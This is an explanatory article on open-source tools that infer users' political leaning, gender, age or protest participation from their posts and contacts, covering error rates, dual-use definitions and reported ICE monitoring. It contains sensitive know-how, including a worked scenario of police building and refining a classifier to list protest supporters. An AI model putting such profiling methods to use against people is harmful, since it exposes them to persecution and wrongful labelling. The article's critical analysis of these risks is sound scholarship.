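# Open-source tools that infer sensitive attributes of social-media users: misuse risks and the limits of protection

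## What is a user classifier, and what makes it dual-use?

A user classifier is software that labels a social-media account based on its posts, profile, contacts or other activity. The label may be an age bracket, gender, home region or political leaning. Computer scientists and social scientists have built these tools for well over a decade, mainly because platforms hold a great deal of what people say but seldom basic survey facts such as their age. They usually publish their software with their papers so that colleagues can check the work and build on it, but anyone else can download it too, including someone who wants a list of accounts that oppose a government.

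### From an account to a label

Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *PolitiSky24*, labelled 8,467 accounts on Bluesky, a social network much like Twitter, by their stance on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris in the 2024 US election. They chose accounts that had posted at least ten times in three feeds about US politics during sixteen days of November 2024. They downloaded each account's posting history and kept up to 1,000 recent posts in English. To label an account's stance on Trump, they used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers, to pick out the five posts closest to supporting him and the five closest to opposing him. They then gave those ten posts to a large language model and asked it to answer "Favor", "Against" or "Neither", give a reason and copy out the relevant passages. They repeated these steps for Harris.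 The resulting dataset records each account's stance on each candidate, along with the model's reasons.

Rostami and colleagues compared the model's labels with those of human experts on a set of test accounts, and the two agreed 81 percent of the time. The account owners were not asked for their own views. Agreement was lowest for users whom the experts judged to have no clear stance. The model labeled 19 percent of them "Favor", typically because the user had shared good news about a candidate without endorsing anyone.

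Some classifiers need far less material. Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*, presented M3, which estimates an account owner's age bracket and gender, and whether the account belongs to an organisation. It uses only the username, screen name, short biography and profile picture, not the posts. Its output is a set of probabilities. In the worked example on the software's download page, PyPI's *M3 Inference*, one account is 99 percent likely to belong to a woman and 98 percent likely to belong to someone in their thirties. Another is 75 percent likely to belong to an organisation, yet M3 also labels it male with 99 percent probability. Anyone who keeps only the most likely label for each attribute will miss that oddity.

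### Reading, inferring, identifying

People often run together three tasks that carry different risks.

One way to classify users is to read what they have declared about themselves. *A Method to Analyze Multiple Social Identities in Twitter Bios* (Pathak, Madani and Joseph, 2021) presents a program that splits a Twitter biography into phrases and keeps those the user means as expressions of identity, such as "proud dad" or a set of pronouns. The program can misread a joke, but the user chose to publish the words.

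Attribute inference means using what is known about a person to estimate a trait they have not stated. M3 does this when it estimates age from a photograph. The Bluesky labels mix stated and inferred votes, since some users had announced their vote and others had only hinted at it.

Deanonymization means linking a pseudonymous account to a named person, or to another account of the same person. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) lists tools that investigators use for this, including Sherlock, which checks whether a username exists on many platforms, and PimEyes, which searches for a person by face. Pathak and colleagues did something related with accounts under real names. They matched Twitter accounts to US voter registrations by first name, last name and place, to be sure they were studying people and not bots. The method found an account for only about 0.5 percent of some 300 million records, but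 its accuracy had been above 90 percent in earlier checks. The voter file then supplied age, sex, race and, in some states, party registration, so no classifier had to infer them.

The results of one task can be used in another. *SOBR* (Emmery, Miotto and colleagues, 2024) collects 235 million posts by Reddit users who had stated something about themselves, for instance by writing "(F34)" to mean a woman of 34. Such statements can serve as labels for training a model to estimate the same traits in people who haven't stated them. An inferred label on a pseudonymous account becomes much more dangerous once somebody has linked the account to a name. *Social-HUMINT* proposes a system that combines both steps in one pipeline by adding inference of unstated attributes to the older search tools, with a human analyst still in charge.

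### Which attributes are sensitive

A sensitive attribute is a trait whose exposure can bring harm or discrimination, such as health, religion, sexuality, ethnicity or political opinion. A harmless classifier can be adapted to infer such a trait with very little engineering. Hovy and Spruit (2016) observed in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing* that, given the right training data, going from predicting age or gender to predicting sexual orientation or religious views only requires changing the target variable. They also asked whether anyone would accept the same error rates after the change. A wrong guess about religion may be more serious than a wrong guess about age that leads to a funny email congratulating a thirty-year-old on retiring.

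The harm from inferring a trait depends on who governs and what the law punishes, so no fixed list can define which traits are sensitive. Pera and Aiello (2025), in *Extracting Participation in Collective Action from Social Media*, trained classifiers to detect whether a Reddit comment names a shared problem, calls on others to act, declares an intention to act or reports having taken part. The classifiers label comments, but grouping the labels by author is trivial. A label showing that somebody went to an anti-war rally has little consequence in Copenhagen, but in Moscow after March 2022, when Russia made it an offence to "discredit" its armed forces, people at such rallies risked a fine and, for a repeated offence, prison.

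The risk depends on time as much as place. In 2019, a woman who asked online about abortion clinics in Alabama was asking about a legal procedure. In June 2022, the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and Alabama's near-total ban took effect. The same question could now interest the police or a hostile relative, even though state bans mostly punish doctors, not patients. Old posts stay online, so a person can't judge when writing a post what a classifier will later infer from it.

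### What a release contains

"Open source" can mean several things, and each gives a stranger a different power.

Emmery and colleagues share their Reddit corpus only with people who sign an agreement, but they published the code that collects it, and they note that pipelines of this kind run within a day on consumer hardware. A stranger who has the code and some way to obtain posts can therefore build something close to the restricted corpus. Obtaining the posts may be the harder part. Lupo, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *DADIT*, had to stop collecting Italian users' tweets in early 2023, when Twitter closed the interface their program used to request data.

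Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained model work, and anyone who has them can use the model without training it. Twitter's terms prevented the M3 team from releasing their training data, but the trained model is public. Its documentation describes a function that needs only a screen name, fetches the profile and picture from the Twitter website and returns the probabilities. A change to the website could break that function, but the model would still work on profiles collected another way. Pera and Aiello's models are also public, along with their code and data. The smaller one needs about 0.007 seconds per comment on an old consumer graphics card, or under two hours for a million comments.

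A stranger with a list of labelled users doesn't need a model, because someone has already classified the users and the stranger only has to search the list. Researchers often remove the names before releasing such data, but this only partly protects users. Lupo and colleagues disguised the account names in the public version of their data and concede that a motivated intruder could probably recover identities with some effort. *Forecasting Political News Engagement on Social Media* (2026) describes a much sparser release, in which each record holds a news source, its partisan lean, the day and a random user number. The researchers admit that someone might still identify a few users from the sequence of sources.

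A hosted demo is a web page that runs the model for the visitor, like the one the Oxford Internet Institute advertised for M3. Such demos open the model to people who can't program, but the host can limit the number of queries, log them or shut the demo down. The host has no such control over weights that someone has already downloaded.

Developers can also combine released classifiers. *Twitter Demographer*, an open package, combines M3 with tools for geolocation and hate-speech detection, and can add any classifier from Hugging Face, the main public repository for models. A classifier released to predict one fairly innocuous label may become part of a profile that its developers did not have in mind.

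### What the tools are good for

The M3 team wanted better population statistics. Twitter's users are younger and more often male than the British public, for example, so a simple count of opinions on Twitter misrepresents the country. Survey researchers correct such a skew by giving more weight to members of groups that are too thin in the sample, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. Suppose that 20,000 women over 40 live in a region and that 400 of them use Twitter. Their inclusion probability, the chance that a member of the group is on the platform, is 400/20,000, or 0.02, and each of them should count as 50 people. In general, if *M(a,g)* is the number of Twitter users of age *a* and gender *g* and *N(a,g)* the number of residents, the inclusion probability is

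π(a,g) = M(a,g) / N(a,g)

and dividing each group's Twitter count by its π, then adding up the groups, gives back the region's population. Wang and colleagues estimated these probabilities from European census figures. A member of the team, Flöck (2020), in *Demographic inference and corrections for non-representativeness*, reports that across 1,101 regions the model with the most detailed age and gender counts came closest to the truth. He adds a fair warning: the method corrects for age, gender and place, and leaves untouched every other way in which people who join Twitter differ from people who don't.

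Public-health researchers have used social media to track infectious disease, and Emmery and colleagues name the early identification of depression as a possible benefit of profiling. Researchers who study polarization need to label users' political leanings. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) inferred the leanings of volunteers who rate the explanatory notes under posts on X, and found that the most active raters tended to be the most polarized. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) scored 382,023 political posts from 4,439 accounts as −1 for left, 0 for centre or 1 for right, and counted an account as left-leaning if its average was below zero.

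Tests for bias also depend on group labels. Hovy and Spruit report that language software of their day worked less well for young people and ethnic minorities, which could be discovered only by knowing who had written the test sentences. Wang and colleagues ran M3 on photographs that other researchers had labelled by gender and skin tone. It got the gender right for 99.3 percent of lighter-skinned faces and 93.4 percent of darker-skinned ones, a smaller gap than that of Microsoft's commercial system (99.3 and 87.1 percent). *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) argues that demonstrating an inference also warns the public about it, and counts that warning among the benefits that, in its view, outweigh the risk of misuse.

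Most of this work needs only totals. *TruthStance* (2026), which describes a dataset of conversations on the platform Truth Social, urges researchers to report findings for groups and to avoid conclusions about individuals. But a user classifier has to label each individual before the researcher can add up the labels, and someone with other aims can use the individual labels directly.

### Two meanings of dual use

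The term "dual use" comes from export control, where the European Union applies it to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. That definition fits a political-stance classifier poorly, because the people most likely to abuse one may have no connection to the military.

Hovy and Spruit use "dual use" to mean the unintended consequences of research done without harmful intent. For example, analyzing writing style can help establish where a historic text came from, but it can also endanger the anonymity of political dissenters. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023), which draws on a survey of language-technology researchers, defines dual use more narrowly, as the malicious reuse of code, data, models or other research products whose makers meant no harm. This excludes unintended side effects, such as a translation program that reproduces gender disparities,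 and work whose main purpose is harmful, such as, in the paper's example, predicting reoffending. Kaffee and colleagues argue that the older definition leaves out malicious reuse. This is slightly unfair, since Hovy and Spruit mention censorship and ask colleagues to watch how other people appropriate the technology. The definitions differ because the older one also covers unintended side effects.

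A stance classifier could wrongly mark a Bluesky reporter who shares campaign news without comment as a Trump supporter. If a harasser downloads the labels and sends threats to everyone under "Favor", both definitions of dual use apply, and the dataset's creators must answer for making the list easy to get. If a well-meaning university team instead uses the labels for a public directory of partisan accounts, the reporter may lose work over it. Under Hovy and Spruit's definition this is still a dual-use problem, so the creators must answer for the error rate on neutral accounts and for how clearly they warned about it. The narrower definition from Kaffee and colleagues excludes it as a side effect, although the reporter is still harmed. That definition also wouldn't apply if a party had commissioned the classifier to blacklist opponents. The classifier's makers would then have to answer for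 building it at all, and careful release terms would be no defence.

Read strictly, the narrow definition leaves out some government uses of classifiers. Kaffee and colleagues tie harm to violence, which they distinguish from sanction, meaning force that those in power regard as justified, such as a legal penalty. The definition would therefore exclude a police force that runs a protest classifier and fines the people it finds under a valid law. Kaffee and colleagues can hardly have intended this, since their checklist for authors asks about surveillance by government institutions.

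Emmery and colleagues call profiling authors from their writing "inherently" dual-use. They consider wrong inferences alongside deliberate abuse, so their usage is closer to the broad sense of the term. The narrow sense is more practical for deciding what to release. It covers harmful reuse of research made for a legitimate purpose, and it counts persecution as harm even when it is lawful. Restricting access may stop a harasser, but it doesn't help a reporter whom a well-meaning user of the same data has mislabelled. That reporter needs a more accurate classifier, or one that declines to answer more often.

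## How does a classifier infer what a user never stated, and how often is it wrong?

Most user classifiers learn from examples, a method called supervised learning. Developers collect accounts whose owners have revealed a trait, let a program find what those accounts have in common, and apply the result to everyone else. As an invented example, suppose a police force wants to use standard methods to find the supporters of a banned protest movement on a platform with 100,000 users, 2,000 of whom (2 percent) support it.

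### From labelled users to a score

The police first need labelled users, meaning some accounts that they know belong to supporters and some that they know don't. The easiest source is what people say about themselves. Cinus, Monti and colleagues (2025), in *On the Inference of Sociodemographics on Reddit*, searched five years of Reddit posts and comments for phrases such as "I'm a democrat" and for codes such as "F27" next to "I" or "my". They found more than 850,000 declarations and dropped the roughly 4 percent of users who contradicted themselves. People declared their party much less readily than their gender or birth year, with only 6,369 declarations of party compared with over 400,000 for each of the other two. Supporters of a banned movement would presumably be even less likely to declare their support, though some may have done so before the ban. The police wouldn't need many of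 them, since Cinus and colleagues found that about 1,000 labelled users were enough for a model to work reliably.

Developers can also have people read profiles and label the users. In *Party Prediction for Twitter* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023), political science students sorted about 2,000 Twitter users into Democrats and Republicans by their biographies. A small program trained on the students' answers then labeled the remaining users. About 96 percent of its labels were right, so the data used to train the study's main classifiers contained some errors.

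The next step turns each account into numbers, which developers call features. These can be word counts, properties of the name or photo, accounts followed or pages liked. Cinus and colleagues counted how often each user had posted in each of Reddit's 10,000 most popular forums and ignored the text of the posts. Each user became a row of 10,000 numbers, most of them zero.

Developers often hide users' own statements of a trait from the classifier during training. When Wang and colleagues trained M3, the age and gender classifier, they found biographies such as "mother of two wonderful kids" and replaced the revealing word with a neutral marker. The classifier then had to rely on other signs of the trait, which also appear in the profiles of people who never stated it.

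Training means working out how much each feature should count. Naive Bayes, which did best in the comparison by Cinus and colleagues, does this by simple counting. For each forum *j*, it compares the share of supporters' posts that appear there, θ(j,1), with the share of other users' posts, θ(j,0). If a new user has posted *x(j)* times in forum *j*, that user's score is

score = log [P(1) / P(0)] + Σ x(j) · log [θ(j,1) / θ(j,0)]

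where P(1) and P(0) are the shares of supporters and others among the labelled users. If supporters write 3 percent of their posts in a forum on press freedom and other people write 1 percent of theirs there, each post in that forum triples the odds that its author is a supporter. A cycling forum may count too, if supporters happen to like cycling. Wang and Singh (2023), in *Mitigating demographic bias of machine learning models on social media*, call such features proxies, because a model can use them in place of a trait that is missing from its data. A program meant to predict who will get vaccinated can pick up gender from people's posts in this way, although nobody gave it anyone's gender.

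The developer can convert the score into a probability and chooses a threshold above which a user gets the label. Raising the threshold improves the labels but leaves more users without one. When Lupo and colleagues required a probability of at least 0.8 for their Italian Twitter users, the quality of the gender labels rose by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, and more than 10 percent of users went unlabelled. For age, quality rose by about 5 points and half the users went unlabelled. Finally, developers test the classifier on labelled users they left out of training.

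### Why contacts give away people who post little

A man who never writes about the protest movement may still follow twelve of its organisers, and a program can use follows as easily as words to infer that he supports it. This works because people tend to befriend and follow others like themselves. Even if he follows none of the organisers, supporters may follow him, and he has less control over who follows him than over what he posts.

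In surveying earlier work, Pelrine and colleagues describe a method that infers a user's political party from only the accounts they follow. It was correct for 78 percent of about 42,000 Twitter users when checked against their voter registrations. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* mentions several other studies that inferred sensitive attributes from social links and group membership.

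Pelrine and colleagues also tested label propagation, which starts from users whose party is known and spreads their labels through a network of retweets. Someone who mostly retweets Republicans is labeled a probable Republican, and that label then helps classify the people connected to them. The method was accurate and fast, and needed less data than the others. But every user in the test had put a political word such as "conservative" or "biden" in their profile, so the test didn't measure how well the method works for people who don't disclose their politics. It also has little data for classifying someone who never retweets.

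### What 90 percent accuracy means for a rare trait

Suppose the police have built a classifier that is right for 90 percent of supporters and for 90 percent of everyone else. If they run it on all 100,000 users, they get this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Others | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| Total | 11,600 | 88,400 | 100,000 |

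The classifier finds 90 percent of the movement's supporters, which is its recall. Of the 11,600 people it flags, 1,800 are supporters, so its precision is 15.5 percent and more than five out of six flagged people don't support the movement.

The cause is the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait. Other users outnumber supporters by 49 to one, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces far more names than correctly flagging most supporters. If half the users were supporters, the same classifier would have a precision of 90 percent. Researchers often test on groups of roughly equal size, as Cinus and colleagues did with their Democrats and Republicans. A good result on such a test doesn't mean the classifier will do as well on a trait that one person in fifty has.

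The police could raise the threshold. If a stricter setting found half the supporters and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else, the list would contain 1,000 supporters and 980 other people. Precision would rise to about 50 percent, but the classifier would miss the other 1,000 supporters.

A researcher who only wants to know how large the movement is has a much easier task. The classifier flagged 11.6 percent of users. If the researcher knows its error rates, the true share follows:

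(0.116 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.02

A tool that is wrong about most of the people it flags can still get the group's total size exactly right. Cinus and colleagues call this kind of estimate quantification and say it is often the more privacy-conscious choice. In practice, though, error rates are never known exactly. Cinus and colleagues report that their own estimates of group shares had average errors below 15 percentage points where data were plentiful and below 18 where data were sparse. An error close to that size would make the estimate useless for a group that makes up 2 percent of the population.

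### Facebook likes and a misread statistic

The best-known study of attribute inference is now mainly of historical interest, but people still quote its results, often wrongly. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied 58,466 US volunteers who had used a Facebook application called myPersonality and shared their profiles and their Likes, which were then public by default. Half of the volunteers had 68 Likes or fewer. The researchers built a table showing which of 55,814 pages each user had liked, compressed it into at most 100 numbers per user, and trained a simple statistical model to predict each trait from those numbers.

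Few of the useful Likes explicitly revealed the attribute being predicted. Fewer than 5 percent of the users labelled as gay had liked an openly gay page, so the model relied on weak but popular signs, such as liking Britney Spears. A single Like gave some information about a user's gender, age or personality, and each further Like added less than the one before.

The study's abstract reports that the model "correctly discriminates" between gay and straight men in 88 percent of cases, between African Americans and Caucasian Americans in 95 percent, and between Democrats and Republicans in 85 percent. These figures are not the percentages of people the model labelled correctly, though they are easy to misread that way, and researchers have done so too. *Toward Psychoinformatics* (2016), for example, reports that sexuality, ethnicity and political attitudes can be predicted from Likes "in more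 than 80% of the cases".

The figures are areas under the curve, or AUCs. An AUC of 0.88 means that if you pick one gay man and one straight man at random, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88 percent of the time. Because each comparison uses one man of each kind, the AUC doesn't reflect how rare gay men are in the sample. Someone searching for gay men would have a long list of individuals instead of pairs, and would have to choose a score threshold.

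In the sample, 4.3 percent of men were labelled gay, so a program that called every man straight would be right 95.7 percent of the time but identify no gay men. The AUC alone doesn't determine the precision of a real search, but we can estimate it by assuming that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A classifier with an AUC of 0.88 would then be right for about 80 percent of the men in each group. Among 1,000 men, it would flag about 34 of the 43 gay men and 194 of the 957 straight men, giving a precision of about 15 percent, similar to that of the police's list.

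Kosinski and colleagues took sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field of the Facebook profile. A gay man who left the field blank was missing from this part of the test, and one who wrote "women" counted as straight. The men who did either are probably those with the most to lose from exposure, so the study can't measure how well the model works on them, and better statistics wouldn't solve this.

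### M3 and the F1 score

M3's developers report another common measure, F1. It combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The police's classifier has an F1 of 0.26 for the label "supporter" and 0.95 for "not a supporter". The average of the two, 0.61, is called the macro F1, and it gives the rare label as much weight as the common one. The same classifier can correctly be described as 90 percent accurate, as having a macro F1 of 0.61, or as having a precision of 15.5 percent. Of these, only the precision measures how likely the police are to be right about a person on the list.

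Wang and colleagues built M3 to work without posts because many users appear only once in a sample of tweets. They began with about 4 million profiles labelled by gender and 1.2 million labelled by age, mostly in English. To cover other languages, they trained a model on profile photos, which vary less between languages than text does, and used its most confident guesses to label more profiles. They also created examples by machine translation. They tested M3 on 4,732 profiles in 32 languages that crowdworkers had labelled. Its macro F1 was 0.915 for gender but only 0.425 for age, where random guesses among the four age brackets would score about 0.21. The crowdworkers also found age hard to judge and often disagreed with one another.

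### From protest comments to protesters

Pera and Aiello's classifiers for Reddit comments come closer to what the police in the example would want. One model detects whether a comment expresses participation in collective action, and another assigns those that do to one of four levels, from naming a shared problem to reporting that the commenter has taken part.

Pera and Aiello started with very little data. They took 50 comments from each of 42 forums about activism and rights and paid crowdworkers to label them. After they removed careless workers and comments without a clear majority label, 369 comments remained. Of these, 202 named a problem or solution, 44 called for action, 14 declared an intention and only 9 reported taking part. The other 100 did none of these things. They then had a language model write about twenty variations on each comment outside the largest class and checked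 the results by hand. This increased the reports of taking part from 9 to 182, all based on the nine real comments.

The researchers tested the models on 809 other comments, which they had labelled themselves. On the yes-or-no question, the best small model reached a macro F1 of 0.65 and the best large one 0.71. When the task was to assign each comment one of the four levels or "none", the scores were 0.44 and 0.52. The small model found 4 of the 13 comments that reported taking part, and the large one found 6. With only 13 such comments, finding one more or one fewer would change the recall by about 8 percentage points.

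The small model's score of 0.65 on the yes-or-no question reflects a recall of 60 percent and a precision of 44 percent, so more than half of the comments it flagged were false alarms. Participation was common in this test, at about one comment in four. If someone ran the model on 100,000 comments of which 2 percent expressed participation, the same error rates would give 1,200 correct flags and 26,460 wrong ones, a precision of about 4 percent. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because all the test comments came from activist forums and contained at least two words typical of activism. Comments on unrelated subjects, such as football, are presumably easier to rule out.

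Labeling a person with these models requires a rule for combining the labels on that person's comments. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* compares three rules for party preference: taking the most frequent label, weighting each label by the model's confidence, and keeping only the most confident label.

The rule for turning flagged comments into a list of people greatly affects how many are wrongly listed. Pera and Aiello's small model wrongly flags 27 percent of the comments that don't express participation. If the police list everyone with at least one flagged comment, and the errors are independent, someone who has never taken an interest in protest but has written ten comments has a 96 percent chance of being listed (1 − 0.73¹⁰).

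Counting each user's flagged comments works better, but not by much. Suppose two users have each written 200 comments. The first has no interest in protest, and the model would wrongly flag about 54 of their comments. The second is an activist who expresses participation in 20 of her comments. The model would correctly flag about 12 of those and wrongly flag about 49 others, for a total of 61. Chance alone can easily move either user's total by six, so many uninvolved people would rank above her. The totals would separate people much more clearly if activists wrote about little besides protest, or if the model made fewer mistakes.

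In their ethics statement, Pera and Aiello write that someone could use their method to develop strategies for misinformation or propaganda, and that they remain committed to minimizing misuse. The statement doesn't mention that a government or an employer could use the classifiers to find people who protest, although this seems the most obvious danger of a tool that detects reports of taking part in a protest. They also say they removed usernames from their data to protect privacy. This helps the people whose comments they collected, but not people whose comments someone else later runs through the released models.

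### When more evidence helps

A second cue can turn a poor list into a fairly good one. Suppose the police's first classifier uses people's words, and that they build another that uses only their contacts. It is equally accurate, and its errors have nothing to do with those of the first. A supporter is nine times as likely as anyone else to be flagged by either one (90 percent against 10), so each flag multiplies the odds by nine:

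(2 / 98) × 9 × 9 = 1.65

Odds of 1.65 to 1 are a probability of about 62 percent. Both classifiers flag the same 1,620 supporters and 980 others. A third cue of the same kind would raise the probability to about 94 percent. This is why several weak signs can together expose someone, even if each is nearly worthless by itself.

The calculation only works if the cues are independent, and posts by the same person usually aren't. For example, a journalist who covers the protests quotes the movement's slogans every week, so the first classifier wrongly flags her each time for the same reason. A hundred such posts aren't a hundred separate pieces of evidence, because they all reflect her job. The same goes for a historian of the movement or someone who constantly makes fun of it. Naive Bayes treats each post as independent evidence (hence "naive"), so it can be extremely confident and wrong.

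Different kinds of cues overlap less, but still overlap. The journalist also follows the organisers she interviews, so the contact classifier is likely to flag her too. Suppose it flags half, rather than a tenth, of the people the first classifier wrongly flagged. The police would then have a list of 1,620 supporters and 4,900 other people, with a precision of about 25 percent instead of the 62 percent they would have calculated.

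### Classifiers fail on people unlike their examples

In the police example so far, the error rates have been the same for everyone. Real classifiers are most accurate for people who resemble those in their training data, who tend to talk openly about the trait.

Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, examined other researchers' reports that they could tell Republicans from Democrats with more than 90 percent accuracy. Cohen and Ruths suspected that these results came from easy cases, so they built three groups of US users: politicians, people who named their politics in their profiles, and "modest" users, who sometimes mentioned politics but didn't declare a side. To label the modest users, they had five crowdworkers read up to ten political tweets by each user, and they kept only users on whom at least three workers agreed.

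A standard classifier, trained and tested separately on each group, was right for 91 percent of the politicians, 84 percent of the declared partisans and 68 percent of the modest users. A coin toss would be right for about half. Even the modest users were easier to classify than average, because Cohen and Ruths had to exclude everyone whose tweets gave the crowdworkers too little information to judge, which was most of the original sample.

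When they trained the classifier on one group and tested it on another, its accuracy was between 54 and 72 percent. (The paper's introduction gives 11 percent for one such test, but no figure in its results table is that low.) The groups talked about different things. The hashtag #obama ranked first among politicians but 568th among modest users, and the features that best separated the parties among politicians were mostly useless for modest users.

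That study was small and used older methods, but later work suggests the same. Pelrine and colleagues found that published accuracies for party prediction on Twitter ranged from 66 to 97 percent. The accuracy of one method varied from 62.5 to 97.2 percent depending on which users its developers tested it on, and was highest for people who followed politicians. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, tested eight publicly available models on twelve collections of texts, mostly news, and found that the models did worse on collections they hadn't been trained on. They then trained new models on a mixture of sources, which helps with unfamiliar texts. They classified texts rather than people, so their study is only indirect evidence about users.

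Lupo and colleagues provide a more direct test. The best single model in their main comparison, trained on Italian Twitter users, had a macro F1 of 0.87 for gender and 0.60 for age in Italy, but 0.74 and 0.46 on German users. M3, which they ran without the users' names, did worse. It classified gender correctly for 80 percent of the German users, but 79 percent of them were men, so labeling everyone male would have been almost as accurate.

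This would be a serious problem for the police, who trained their classifier on people who had declared their support, probably before the ban, but want to find people who keep quiet. In Cohen and Ruths's study, accuracy fell from 90 to 68 percent between kinds of users. If the police's classifier lost as much accuracy, for supporters and others alike, it would flag 32,720 people, of whom 1,360 would be supporters. Precision would drop to about 4 percent. The police might not notice, because they would have no list of quiet supporters to test the classifier on.

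### Wrong labels do harm too

Such tools can be dangerous even when they are inaccurate, because people can suffer from a false label as well as a true one.

Twitter inferred users' gender for advertising and showed the result in their account settings, where few people looked. For *A little bird told me your gender* (2021), Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues asked users to check theirs in a four-day online survey in May 2020. Of the 109 who answered, 21 (19 percent) found the wrong gender. In this small sample, the label was wrong for 6 of 24 gay men and 2 of 25 straight men.

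The gap between gay and straight men rests on eight wrong labels and could easily be chance, so Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues go too far when they take it as confirmation that Twitter feminized gay men more than straight men. They recruited people through Twitter, and those who had already had trouble with their gender label may have been more willing to answer. Sixteen respondents had told Twitter their gender, so Twitter had little to infer about them, and most of the others couldn't remember whether they had. The 19 percent is therefore a rough indication and not an error rate for Twitter as a whole. Regardless of sample size, Twitter's system and M3 can't be right about people who are neither male nor female, because those are their only two labels.

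Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out that being misgendered can make people feel rejected and damage their self-esteem. They also note that advertisers can tolerate many errors. An advertiser who shows a razor ad to the wrong person loses a fraction of a cent and has little reason to fix a mistake that mainly affects someone else.

Kosinski and colleagues warn that predictions of personal attributes, "even if incorrect", could threaten someone's freedom or life. They give the example of a shop that infers from a woman's purchases that she is pregnant and sends her vouchers for baby products. If she is unmarried and her family would consider the pregnancy a disgrace, she may be in danger even if she isn't pregnant.

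In the protest example, 9,800 people are on the police's list by mistake. If the police question everyone on it, more than five-sixths of the people they question will not be supporters of the movement. Some may find it hard to clear themselves, since no document proves that a person doesn't support something. If the police mainly want to frighten people away from protests, they may not care much about precision, because arrests that seem arbitrary can frighten even those who have done nothing.

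The list is also useful to the police despite its errors. If they read 11,600 accounts chosen at random, they would expect to find 232 supporters. Among the 11,600 that the classifier flagged, they would find 1,800. A precision of 15.5 percent is too low for a flag to prove that someone is a supporter, but the list helps officers choose which accounts to read first, and they can discard the obvious mistakes as they read.

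Better accuracy wouldn't make the tool safe either. It would take many of the 9,800 off the list, but it would also add some of the 200 supporters the police had missed.

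## Who could misuse these tools, and what use has been documented?

A label harms someone only when somebody acts on it. To do that, a misuser usually has to select accounts by their labels, identify the people behind them, and then act against those people. A user classifier performs only the first step. The other two require different tools and often legal powers, so the same list of accounts is more useful to a police force than to a lone harasser.

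| Misuser | Selection | Identification | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| State agency | Critics, protesters, members of a minority | Orders to platforms, face search, location data | Questioning, visa refusal, arrest |
| Employer or insurer | Applicants who seem risky | Comes first, since applicants give their names | Rejection, higher price |
| Political campaign | Voters who seem open to a message | Matching with the voter file | Tailored advertising, or discouraging people from voting |
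| Harasser | People with a disliked identity or opinion | Username search; often unnecessary | Threats, publishing an address, complaints to an employer |

A harasser can often skip identification because a threat sent to a pseudonymous account still reaches its owner.

The evidence for these misuses varies a lot. A misuse is documented if someone is on record as doing it. It is plausible if people have carried out every step, but have not been shown to do so with a released classifier. It is speculative if an essential step has no known example. State monitoring of political opinion on social media is therefore documented, but state use of an open research classifier is only plausible.

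### What US immigration enforcement wants to infer

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), has at least three overlapping efforts to monitor social media. News reports often treat them as one, though they have different purposes.

The first is meant to protect ICE's own staff and buildings. The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You’re Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025) quotes a procurement document under which contractors would classify posts about the agency as positive, neutral or negative, and report how many negative references they find from week to week. If a post looks suspicious, the contractor must search its author's history for signs of a "proclivity for violence". These include pictures of weapons, but also "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies". The document mentions "psychological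 profiles" but doesn't explain how contractors would make them.

The contractor then has to identify the author. ICE asked for a photograph, partial name and date of birth, likely city, employer, school and relatives. It also asked for software that can search the internet for a face. The document closely resembles one from 2020 that led to a $5.5 million contract with the defence contractor Barbaricum, so the plan predates the current administration.

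In December 2026, the *Christian Science Monitor* and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published an investigation of this effort. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a May 2025 DHS document lets contractors track activity on platforms including Facebook, X, Reddit and Bluesky, estimate users' locations, look for deleted posts, and compile psychological profiles. ICE's Homeland Security Investigations and Office of Professional Responsibility oversee the work. An August 2025 privacy assessment states that ICE won't notify the people whose information it collects. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that the government sought daily reports on "negative references to ICE".

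The second effort is a software contract. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) reported in October that ICE had agreed to pay $5.7 million over five years, through the reseller Carahsoft, for licences to Zignal Labs, a monitoring platform that the Pentagon and the Israeli military also use. Neowin's *ICE now using AI software* describes a system that scans eight billion posts a day and supplies its users with selected feeds. According to beSpacific's *ICE is building a social media panopticon*, Zignal's publicity says the tool has used emblems and patches to confirm which operators were involved in an event. That is a form of group identification, but the publicity doesn't establish what ICE does with the software.

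The third is a plan for round-the-clock monitoring to find people ICE wants to arrest. In October 2025, DHS published a request for information, a way to learn from companies whether a plan is feasible before offering a contract. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS solicits investigation and analytical services to support ICE operations* quotes the draft work statement, under which contractors would provide "person-specific information" such as addresses, vehicles and associates, to help target individuals for arrest. VTDigger reported that ICE wanted at least 12 contract workers in Vermont and 16 in California, and that work could begin in May 2026. The Brooklyn Eagle describes analysts working in shifts, with deadlines measured in minutes. Most of this work is locating people ICE already wants to find, so a user classifier might add little. According to the draft, ICE's use of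 social media and other open sources for enforcement had so far met with "limited success".

Together, the documents and reports describe systems that infer attitude towards ICE, readiness for violence, psychological profile, location, identity and personal connections. Attitude towards a government agency is a political opinion, so at least one of these attributes is sensitive. The published lists don't include religion, health or sexuality.

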